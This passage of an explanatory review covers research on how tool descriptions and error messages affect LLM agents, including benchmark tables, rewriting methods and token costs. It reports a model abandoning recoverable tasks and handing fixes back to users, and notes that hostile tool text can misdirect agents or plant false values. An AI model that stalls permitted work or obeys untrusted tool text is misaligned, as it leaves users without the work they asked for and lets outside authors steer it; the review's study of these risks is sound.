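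One sentence suggesting a terminal command nearly halved the average recovery rate. GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, almost always gave up. In 48 of its 68 failures, its final message left the fix to the user, although it could have logged in itself. Recovery rates were about the same when the text named the login tool as when it gave only the cause, so the main benefit came from leaving out the command.

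The gap between Astra's loss and GPT-5.5's is 51 points, with a 95% interval of 29 to 72, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The steady rise across the generations is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol differ by only four points, and Luna, which belongs to the newest generation, lost less than either. Xu and Wu connect Astra's result with OpenAI's warning to developers that the model can take written boundaries too seriously and may return to the user before the work is done.

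Some of what the experiment counts as failure could be reasonable caution. In the published example, the command belongs to a Reddit program, but the failed call was to a ticket service. A model that gets such an odd instruction might be right to check with the user before reusing a password from earlier in the conversation. The scoring counts that as a failure because the ticket doesn't exist at the end of the turn.

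### When does the error text matter?

For four of the seven kinds of failure, the fault lay in the call itself, such as a missing argument or a value in the wrong format. There the text made almost no difference, and average recovery under every message was within four points of the rate under "Operation failed." The model could see its own call and work out what to change. The other three kinds had causes that the model could not see in its call:

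| Text | Expired credentials | Missing permission | Rate limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare notice | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| Cause | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| Cause and general advice | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| Cause and the right tool | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| Cause and a wrong tool | 81% | 0% | 66% |
| Cause and a step outside the tools | 45% | 0% | 8% |

A server with a rate limit rejects calls when it has received too many requests. When the error message was uninformative, the models usually tried again, which worked. When the message gave the cause, most of them stopped. The general advice was GitHub's "Wait before retrying.", which an agent without a clock cannot follow. Naming the call to repeat raised recovery to 88%. The simulation exaggerates the benefit of retrying because it accepts a second call immediately, while a real service might reject it again.

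Xu and Wu conclude that the agents "did what the step said". The results for the wrong tool fit this conclusion less well. Telling a model to close a ticket before creating one barely lowered recovery, so the models either ignored the advice or tried it and then carried on. With rate limits, the wrong advice even helped, since following it at least meant making a call. The serious harm came from advice that gave the model a reason to stop.

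This may explain why stronger models did better in one study and worse in the other. Fan, Wang and colleagues gave agents files to inspect and code to run, so a capable model could find a mistake and work around it. In the credentials test, a model that stopped never made the call that would have shown that the advice was unnecessary.

### Do descriptions have the same effect?

A description containing "Run `weather-cli --auth` before using this tool" gives a model the same impossible instruction as the Reddit message, but earlier. In an application without a terminal, it could cause a missed call. The difference between visible and hidden causes probably applies to descriptions too. A model can often infer from the schema that `city` needs a city, but it can learn only from the text that the readings are three hours old, so a false statement about the readings should do more harm than one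 about `city`.

The effect may not be the same size for tool descriptions as for error messages. An error message arrives just after a failed call, when the model has to decide what to do next, while a description appears near the start of the prompt among many others. In the CodeCompass experiment, for example, the agent often skipped a tool that both the prompt and the description told it to use.

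Other experiments confirm that where a text appears matters. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models advice after failed calls and varied its position. When the advice replaced the record of the failed call, Llama models had serious trouble stopping after errors they could not fix. They did not have this problem when the same advice came after the record, in a new user message. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code came from a tool, and in none of 22 when it appeared as an earlier statement by the assistant. Neither study tested descriptions, so nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra would take a bad description as literally as it took a bad error message.

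### How much authority should tool text have?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. An instruction normally takes the rank of the message that contains it. Tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some.

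Read literally, this gives tool descriptions much more authority than error messages. The model receives tool descriptions in a system or developer message, so a sentence such as "Always use this tool first" could carry the developer's authority there, but it would carry none in an error message. With MCP, the description and the error message may both have been written by the same person, someone the developer doesn't know.

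The *Model Spec* allows a model to correct for this in some cases. Quoted text and text marked as untrusted have no authority even inside a developer's message, and a model should set aside an instruction that it suspects is mistaken. It should also consider how trustworthy a tool is before calling it.

Anthropic's account relies more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith name three "principals" whose interests Claude serves: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users. A third-party tool's author is not one of them. But an operator chose to connect the tool, and Anthropic's software puts its description into the system prompt along with the operator's instructions. According to the constitution, Anthropic may give Claude separate guidelines on tool integrations.

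*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority to govern the task. If a developer tells an assistant to obey a permission checker, the checker's verdict is binding because the developer said so. A document's text may describe a decision as binding, but arriving through a tool gives that text no authority.

One reason for models to obey a tool's description is that its writer knows the tool and they don't. Some correct instructions look like mistakes. For example, the people-search service described earlier does expect `51,200` as a range of company sizes, but a sceptical model might wrongly change it. Most of the descriptions compared with the code also matched it. If models ignored all advice from tools, they would lose the help that raised recovery from 0% to 53% when a permission was missing.

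One reason to check a tool's description is that nobody may have compared it with the code since the last change, and the model can't do so itself. Another is that a hostile description can misdirect an agent. Shi and colleagues therefore advise application developers not to trust a tool's text by default, but to check it before a model sees it and to have the application itself ask for confirmation before consequential actions.

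The two positions conflict less if a model's trust in a sentence depends on what the sentence is about. A model can reasonably accept what a description says about formats and inputs until a result contradicts it. It should trust a promise of safety much less, because it would discover that the trading tool doesn't ask for approval only after the order had gone through. It should follow instructions about anything beyond the tool itself, such as which tool to call first, only as far as the developer or user would want.

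Checking every description during a conversation would be slow, so it makes sense to do most of the checking beforehand. When Guo and colleagues had an agent annotate tools, they told it to run "a minimal, low-risk test call" whenever a tool's behaviour was unclear. This works well for a search tool, but a call to test whether a trading tool asks for approval might place a real order, so somebody has to read the code or test the tool on a simulated account.

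## How much do better descriptions help?

Rewriting tool descriptions usually helps, but the gain ranges from about one point on a simple benchmark to more than 30 points on one set of financial tasks. A few rewrites made results worse. The effect depends a lot on how poor the original descriptions were and how many tools the model has to choose from.

### One rewrite, four models

Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the tool descriptions in the MCP-Universe benchmark to meet their six-component standard. Four models then attempted its 231 tasks:

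| Model | Tasks completed, original text | Tasks completed, new text | Steps per task, original text | Steps per task, new text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain over the four models is 5.85 points. The changes in each of the benchmark's six domains, in percentage points, are much more uneven:

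| Domain (number of tasks) | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-Coder | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3-Next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance (40) | +17.5 | +32.5 | +17.5 | +15.0 |
| Code repositories (33) | +15.1 | +15.2 | did not run | 0 |
| Location and navigation (45) | +22.1 | +6.7 | 0 | +2.2 |
| 3D design (19) | +5.3 | −5.2 | 0 | +10.5 |
| Browser automation (39) | +2.6 | −2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Web search (55) | 0 | −1.8 | −9.1 | +7.3 |

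Results improved in 13 of the 24 combinations and got worse in 4. Across the 23 that ran, the median change was only 2.6 points. Three of the four losses and three of the 13 gains were differences of one task each. In the remaining loss, on web search, GLM-4.5 went from 15 completed tasks to 10.

The finance result is the most convincing, because all four models gained at least 15 points. The web-search row is the least reliable, because the original scores of three models come from an earlier study that used a different search server. Those three models scored the same or lower on web search with the new descriptions. Qwen3-Next, which used the same server with both sets of descriptions, completed none of the 55 tasks with the original set and four with the new one. The change of server may therefore have hidden some benefit of the new descriptions for the other three models.

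### Did better text make the agents slower?

The number of steps per task, each roughly one call to the model, rose by a median of 67%. Hasan and colleagues present this increase as the trade-off for the higher success rate. In one map-based task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps with the new descriptions instead of 9, but passed 10 of the 11 automatic checks instead of 8.

However, the median combines three large increases (54%, 81% and 102%) with a fall of 26%. The fall was for Qwen3-Next, the only model that the researchers ran both ways. The three increases come from comparisons with the earlier study, whose setup may have differed in ways that affect the number of steps.

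Qwen3-Next also received a shorter rewrite, containing only each tool's purpose, guidelines and limitations, to save room in its context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). Perhaps only the full text encourages models to explore more. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a difference in setup, so the 67% is weak evidence that better descriptions slow agents down.

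### Which parts of a description help?

Hasan and colleagues then gave models only some components of the new text, in five combinations of model and domain. The table adds the original scores for comparison. Its last column gives the total across all five combinations, out of 192 tasks.

| Description | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Location, GPT-4.1 | Repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 | Tasks completed |
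| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 40.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% | 41 |
| All components | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% | 57 |
| All except examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 12.7% | 52 |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% | 52 |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% | 49 |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% | 50 |
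| Purpose and parameter explanations | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% | 40 |

No set of components was best everywhere. In finance, purpose and guidelines alone beat the full text by ten points, and the wording may explain this. According to the guidelines for the share-price tool, its prices lag by a day, so a model should request an extra day at the end of the range. The limitations, which GPT-4.1 mini also wrote, included the remark "this contradiction requires disambiguation", which a model cannot act on.

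Descriptions that combined the tool's purpose with parameter explanations did worst overall and no better than the original text. The explanations may have mostly repeated the schema, which the model receives anyway. An explanation helps only if it adds something the schema leaves out, so this result is consistent with the earlier finding that models need to know a parameter's allowed values.

Dropping the examples made no statistically significant difference in any of the five combinations, but each had only 19 to 55 tasks, so a loss of several points could easily have gone undetected. Examples may be more useful for complicated inputs. For the cloud-network tools discussed earlier, three worked examples raised the exact-match scores of three of the four models.

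The best set of components may also depend on the model. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the contents of tool documentation into 17 fields and added or removed one field at a time. A single change moved task success by 6.3 points on average. On the same data-analysis tasks, 12 of the 17 changes helped at least one of GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and hurt another. Removing the labels that mark parameters as optional lowered success for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 points for Haiku. Some of these reversals may be chance, since identical runs also differ. Stating the conditions under which a tool may be called had a more consistent effect, raising GPT-4o's success by 0.75 to 11.25 points in all three domains that the paper reports.

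### How does automatic rewriting work?

Hasan and colleagues had to run tools by hand to find out how they fail, which is impractical for thousands of tools. Researchers have automated the work in several ways:

- **EasyTool** has a language model condense long documentation into short instructions with a uniform layout. It never runs the tool.
- **Play2Prompt** tries out each tool separately, then has a strong model improve the description based on what happened.
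- **DRAFT** repeats a cycle of calling the tool, examining the results and revising the description.

EasyTool can't discover anything that the documentation leaves out. The other two can, but they have to repeat the process for every new tool, and some tools are unsafe to try out.

Trace-Free+, the method that Guo and colleagues introduced in February 2026, tries to avoid both problems. It learns from the failures of one set of tools how to write descriptions for others. A trace is a record of an agent's run, and the training has four stages:

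1. An agent tries out real web services to find those that work. This leaves 991 tools for training, and a language model writes 2,189 requests that each need several of them.
2. A model rewrites every description according to general guidelines, such as stating the expected formats and common errors.
3. An agent attempts the requests. Software compares its failed runs with the correct ones, extracts rules from the differences and adds the relevant rules to each description.
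4. A small model, Qwen3-4B, learns to write these final descriptions. At first, 90% of its training examples include a summary of the runs. Later, only 10% do.

By the end of training, the small model has to write the same kind of description with almost no traces to work from. For a new tool, it gets only the name, the schema and the original description.

The paper's example is a tool for Walk Score, a service that rates how easy it is to get around a place on foot. The original description was just "Get Walk Score". Its explanation of the `format` parameter came from an unrelated film service and offered a choice of "movie, series, episode". Without calling the tool, Trace-Free+ wrote that:

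- latitude must be between −90 and 90, and longitude between −180 and 180
- `bike` and `transit` accept only the exact text "1"
- `format` must be "json" or empty
- the tool is not suitable for live traffic or historical trends

The first follows from geography. The second and third are claims about one server, and a schema that defines these parameters as text does not imply them. The model must have relied on similar services in its training data or on knowledge of Walk Score itself. The original description also asked for a URL-encoded address (one with its spaces and symbols converted to codes), but the model's new text forbids encoding.

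Guo and colleagues consider this a correction, and the new text may well be right. But they acknowledge that the method can invent limits that a server does not enforce, and they have not measured how often this happens. An invented limit could make a model avoid a call that would have worked. Automatic rewriting can therefore turn a vague description into a false one, which is worse if the new text sounds more authoritative.

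### What does Trace-Free+ gain?

GPT-4.1 used the new descriptions on StableToolBench, a benchmark of web services. These are the shares of requests it completed, under teacher forcing:

| Descriptions | Requests with several steps | Requests with one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Rewritten from general guidelines | 41.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained without any traces | 44.1% | 59.0% |
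| Trace-Free+ | 44.6% | 60.7% |

Trace-Free+ beat the original text by 11.1 points on multi-step requests. General guidelines alone, which need no training, provided 8.0 of those points and did slightly better than Trace-Free+ on single-step requests. The traces added only half a point here to what the model learned without them.

The gain on multi-step requests is also concentrated in one of the three groups that the figures average. That group is the smallest, with 61 requests. With the version trained without traces, its success rate rose from 17.6% to 41.8%, while the other two groups gained 5.1 and 2.5 points.

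The traces made a bigger difference on another benchmark, RestBench. With access to all 54 tools of a film database, GPT-4.1 completed 49.5% of requests using the original text, 57.7% using the version trained without traces, and 74.9% using Trace-Free+. On Spotify's 40 tools, the rate rose from 34.9% to 49.3% with Trace-Free+.

Guo and colleagues also tested larger collections by adding unneeded tools to each request, sometimes 150 or more. Averaged over the collection sizes, models completed 61% more requests with Trace-Free+ than with the original text, and their success rate fell about 29% less as the list grew. The 61% is a relative increase, such as a rise from 20% to about 32%. About nine-tenths of the added tools were chosen at random from other categories, because a harder task might have hidden the differences between descriptions. The advantage could be smaller in a company with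 150 similar tools.

Gains were much smaller on BFCL. Better descriptions raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by at most 1.4 points, to 86.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by at most 2.4 points. BFCL items offer only one to three tools on average, so a model has few chances to confuse them.

EasyTool shows that a rewriting method can become outdated. Its prompts were designed for models such as the original ChatGPT, and with GPT-4.1 on StableToolBench, its condensed descriptions did worse than the originals. In the group of 61 requests, GPT-4.1 completed 41.4% of individual steps with EasyTool's descriptions and 50.7% with the originals. But condensed text is not always worse for newer models. On RestBench, EasyTool's descriptions beat the originals by 3.0 points on the film database and 8.3 on Spotify.

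### Is one rewrite enough?

In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested automatic rewriting on a chat assistant already in use. A language model in the assistant sends each request to one or more of nine "skills", such as people search or email, which work much like tools. The team scored these choices on 372 expert-written test requests using F1, which falls when a skill gets requests it should not get or misses ones it should.

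| Source of the description | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| People, after manual tuning | 79.4 |
| A model that saw only the skill's name | 78.4 |
| One rewrite by a model that saw examples of wrong choices | 79.2 |
| Up to ten rounds of rewriting | 79.2 |

Tuning one skill by hand took two hours, while the automatic process took 3.8 minutes. Extra rounds of rewriting added nothing.

The match with human writing is limited evidence that models write descriptions as well as people do, because the researchers replaced only one description at a time and kept the human-tuned text for the other eight skills. Even a description written from the skill's name alone lowered the average by just one point. The test doesn't measure how well the assistant would work if a model wrote all nine descriptions.

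Zhou and colleagues also tested rewriting on ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools with very sparse descriptions. When software first had to search the whole collection for candidates, one round of rewriting raised F1 by 4.5 points. Ten rounds raised it by 4.7 and thirty by 5.1, so most of the benefit came from the first. With a fixed list of 3 to 15 tools, F1 started at about 91 and rewriting added less than one point. On these fixed lists, descriptions that a model wrote without seeing any errors lowered F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points compared with the sparse originals. If a developer has a small set of tools that already works, asking a model to polish the descriptions without showing it what went wrong may therefore lower F1.

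Lu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how much effort is worthwhile. Their method repeatedly revises the documentation for a particular agent and takes nearly 13 minutes per tool. It almost doubled that agent's task success on average and did much better than EasyTool and DRAFT. The studies may disagree because Zhou and colleagues scored only the choice of skill or tool, whereas Lu and colleagues' agent also had to write correct arguments and finish the task. One rewrite may be enough to distinguish two tools but not to explain every parameter.

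Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a similar process in which Claude reads records of failed runs and improves the tools. On tasks kept aside for testing, Claude's versions of the company's internal Slack and Asana tools did better than the ones people had written. But Claude could change the code as well as the descriptions, so the result doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. That effect is clearer in a smaller example, where Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to web searches, skewing the results, until Anthropic improved the search tool's description.

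### What do longer descriptions cost?

Anthropic tells developers that detailed descriptions are "by far the most important factor" in how well tools work, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each. The application sends those sentences to the model again at every step, so the cost adds up:

```
tokens spent on descriptions = steps × tools × tokens per description
```

Suppose an application offers 50 tools and a rewrite lengthens each description from 60 tokens to 300. With GPT-4.1's averages from MCP-Universe, the totals per task would be:

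```
original text: 5.24 × 50 × 60  ≈  15,700 tokens
new text:      8.08 × 50 × 300 ≈ 121,200 tokens
```

That is almost eight times as many, though it would be five times if the number of steps stayed the same. Providers can store the processed text and charge less to reuse it, but the descriptions still take up room in the context window. Anthropic estimates that a simple example adds 20 to 50 tokens and one with nested values adds 100 to 200.

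The extra tokens can still be cheaper than a better model. With the new descriptions, the small Qwen3-Next completed 21.2% of the MCP-Universe tasks, slightly more than the much larger Qwen3-Coder did with the original descriptions.

Loading descriptions on demand is another way to save tokens. With Anthropic's tool search, for instance, the model searches for a tool when it needs one instead of receiving every definition at the start. The description then affects both whether the search finds the tool and whether the model chooses it. Wording may matter more in this setup, since the model can't call a tool that the search misses.

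Zhou and colleagues found that descriptions written for one setup are not ideal for the other. When software had to search for candidate tools, descriptions tuned on fixed lists gained at most 1.0 point, compared with 4.5 points for descriptions tuned for search. But the 4.5 is an average over 48 tools that had wrongly turned up in searches, while the 1.0 covers all 100 tools tested. If the other 52 tools had gained nothing, the average for search-tuned descriptions would be about 2.2, so their gain is probably closer to double that of list-tuned descriptions than quadruple.

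Search also returns many tools that the model doesn't need. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 retrieved 90% of the relevant tools, but only 20% of what it retrieved was relevant. The model still had to pick out the right tools, and descriptions that clearly state each tool's limits are meant to help with that.

### Do the strongest models still need good descriptions?

A stronger model can infer more from a schema and may already know the service from training, so it should probably gain less from better descriptions. Some results from 2026 fit this. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about digital models of buildings. Letting them look up documentation raised the weaker model's accuracy by 4.9 points but made no measurable difference to the stronger one. The stronger model had probably learned the test's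 software library in training, since the library was well established, so the result may not hold for a company's private tools.

*KaliBench* (2026) tests whether models can write commands for security software. Documentation gave the largest gains, mainly by improving the commands' arguments. It also narrowed the gap in overall scores between models, which suggests that weaker models benefited more. Models still differed widely in how often they got the whole command exactly right.

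Other results fit this pattern less well. In the MCP-Universe test, GPT-4.1 gained the most and GLM-4.5, which had the best original score, gained almost nothing. But Qwen3-Next had the lowest original score and gained only half as much as GPT-4.1. The small gains of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were measured on BFCL, where there is little room to improve, and not on the harder benchmarks where GPT-4.1 gained a lot. A fair comparison would test strong and weak models on the same large set of poorly described tools.

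Making the text worse also still affects newer models. As described earlier, an obscure description of the right tool more than doubled GPT-6.1 Sol's selection errors, a larger proportional rise than in the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the experiment with error messages, a single piece of bad advice hurt GPT-6 Astra's performance the most.

These findings are compatible if the benefit depends on whether the model could have worked out the missing information. A strong model can work out that latitude can't exceed 90 degrees, but not how old a weather service's readings are. As models improve, general advice and restated schemas will probably become less useful, but facts that only the tool's developer knows should stay useful.

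Descriptions may also no longer be the main weakness. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) disturbed different parts of the tool-calling process for seven models. The models succeeded on 97.9% of tasks without any disturbance, 91.8% when the tool interface was changed, and 45.5% when tool outputs were corrupted or incomplete. A developer whose tools return unreliable data will gain more by fixing that than by rewriting descriptions.

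### Rewriting, training or redesign?

A team that wants fewer errors can also train the model or change the tools. Guo and colleagues compared training the model with rewriting the tool descriptions, using Qwen3-4B as the agent. They trained it on tool-use tasks from the same collection as StableToolBench, then tested it on StableToolBench and on RestBench, whose tools were unlike those in its training.

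| Agent and descriptions | StableToolBench | RestBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained agent, original text | 37.4% | 54.1% |
| Untrained agent, Trace-Free+ text | 40.1% | 62.1% |
| Trained agent, original text | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Trained agent, Trace-Free+ text | 41.8% | 62.9% |

On familiar kinds of tools, training the model and rewriting the descriptions helped equally, and doing both helped a little more. On unfamiliar kinds, rewriting added eight points, while training added less than one. A team that keeps adding new tools would have to repeat the training, but it can rewrite a description at any time and use it with several models. Training works better for problems that no description can fix, such as a model's strong expectation about a tool's name.

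Practice with the tools can also improve their descriptions. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) gave models several chess tools with identical interfaces. Each tool suggested a move, and some suggested much better moves than others, but their definitions didn't show which. Trace-Free+ could not help here because the schemas were the same. The researchers' method, ToolObserver, has an agent play, then has a second model study the games and update the descriptions. Across the benchmark's three environments, it beat earlier methods by 18.6% on average.

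An agent can also keep what it learns in a separate memory. In *PREPING* (2026), an agent sets itself practice tasks before it serves any users. The resulting memory still improved the agent's performance after the researchers removed the parameter descriptions, which shortened the documentation by 24% to 29%. Adding irrelevant documentation did more harm than removing those descriptions.

Redesigning the tools is sometimes the most powerful option and sometimes the riskiest. Zhou and colleagues argue that no wording can separate two skills that are meant to handle the same requests. They cite two skills whose F1 rose by about 30 points on the training requests without a matching gain in the test. They write that neither skill beat the human-written text, although their table shows both slightly ahead. The argument is still sound, because if a company has two tools that both look up employees,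 a developer has to decide which one should handle a request before anyone can describe the difference.

Anthropic suggests building tools around whole tasks. A single `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it could replace separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event. This gives the model fewer choices to get wrong. Anthropic also advises grouping related operations into one tool with an `action` parameter, but this may just move the choice from the tool's name to its arguments. In the earlier experiment with 168 operations, merging many functions into one tool lowered scores considerably.

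Whether a redesign helps also depends on the model. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) tested four Qwen models with different tools for finding the cause of a failure in a large software system. More structured tools helped the three weaker models locate the fault, but not Qwen3.7-Plus. Tools that analysed the evidence helped all four, and the stronger models improved more at identifying the type of fault. A further tool that proposed a likely culprit helped three models and hurt Qwen3-8B, which rarely called it. In the study of building models, specialised tools didn't help the stronger language model and lowered the weaker one's accuracy by 10.2 points, because it kept calling them without making progress. The tools were designed as if every building file organised its data in the same way, but many files don't.

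The choice often depends on what a person can change. The developer of an MCP server can change the code, the schema and the text. Someone who only connects to that server can't change the code but can still replace the descriptions. Hasan and colleagues did this in their experiment, using a small program that replaced a server's descriptions before the model received them, and an application developer could do the same.
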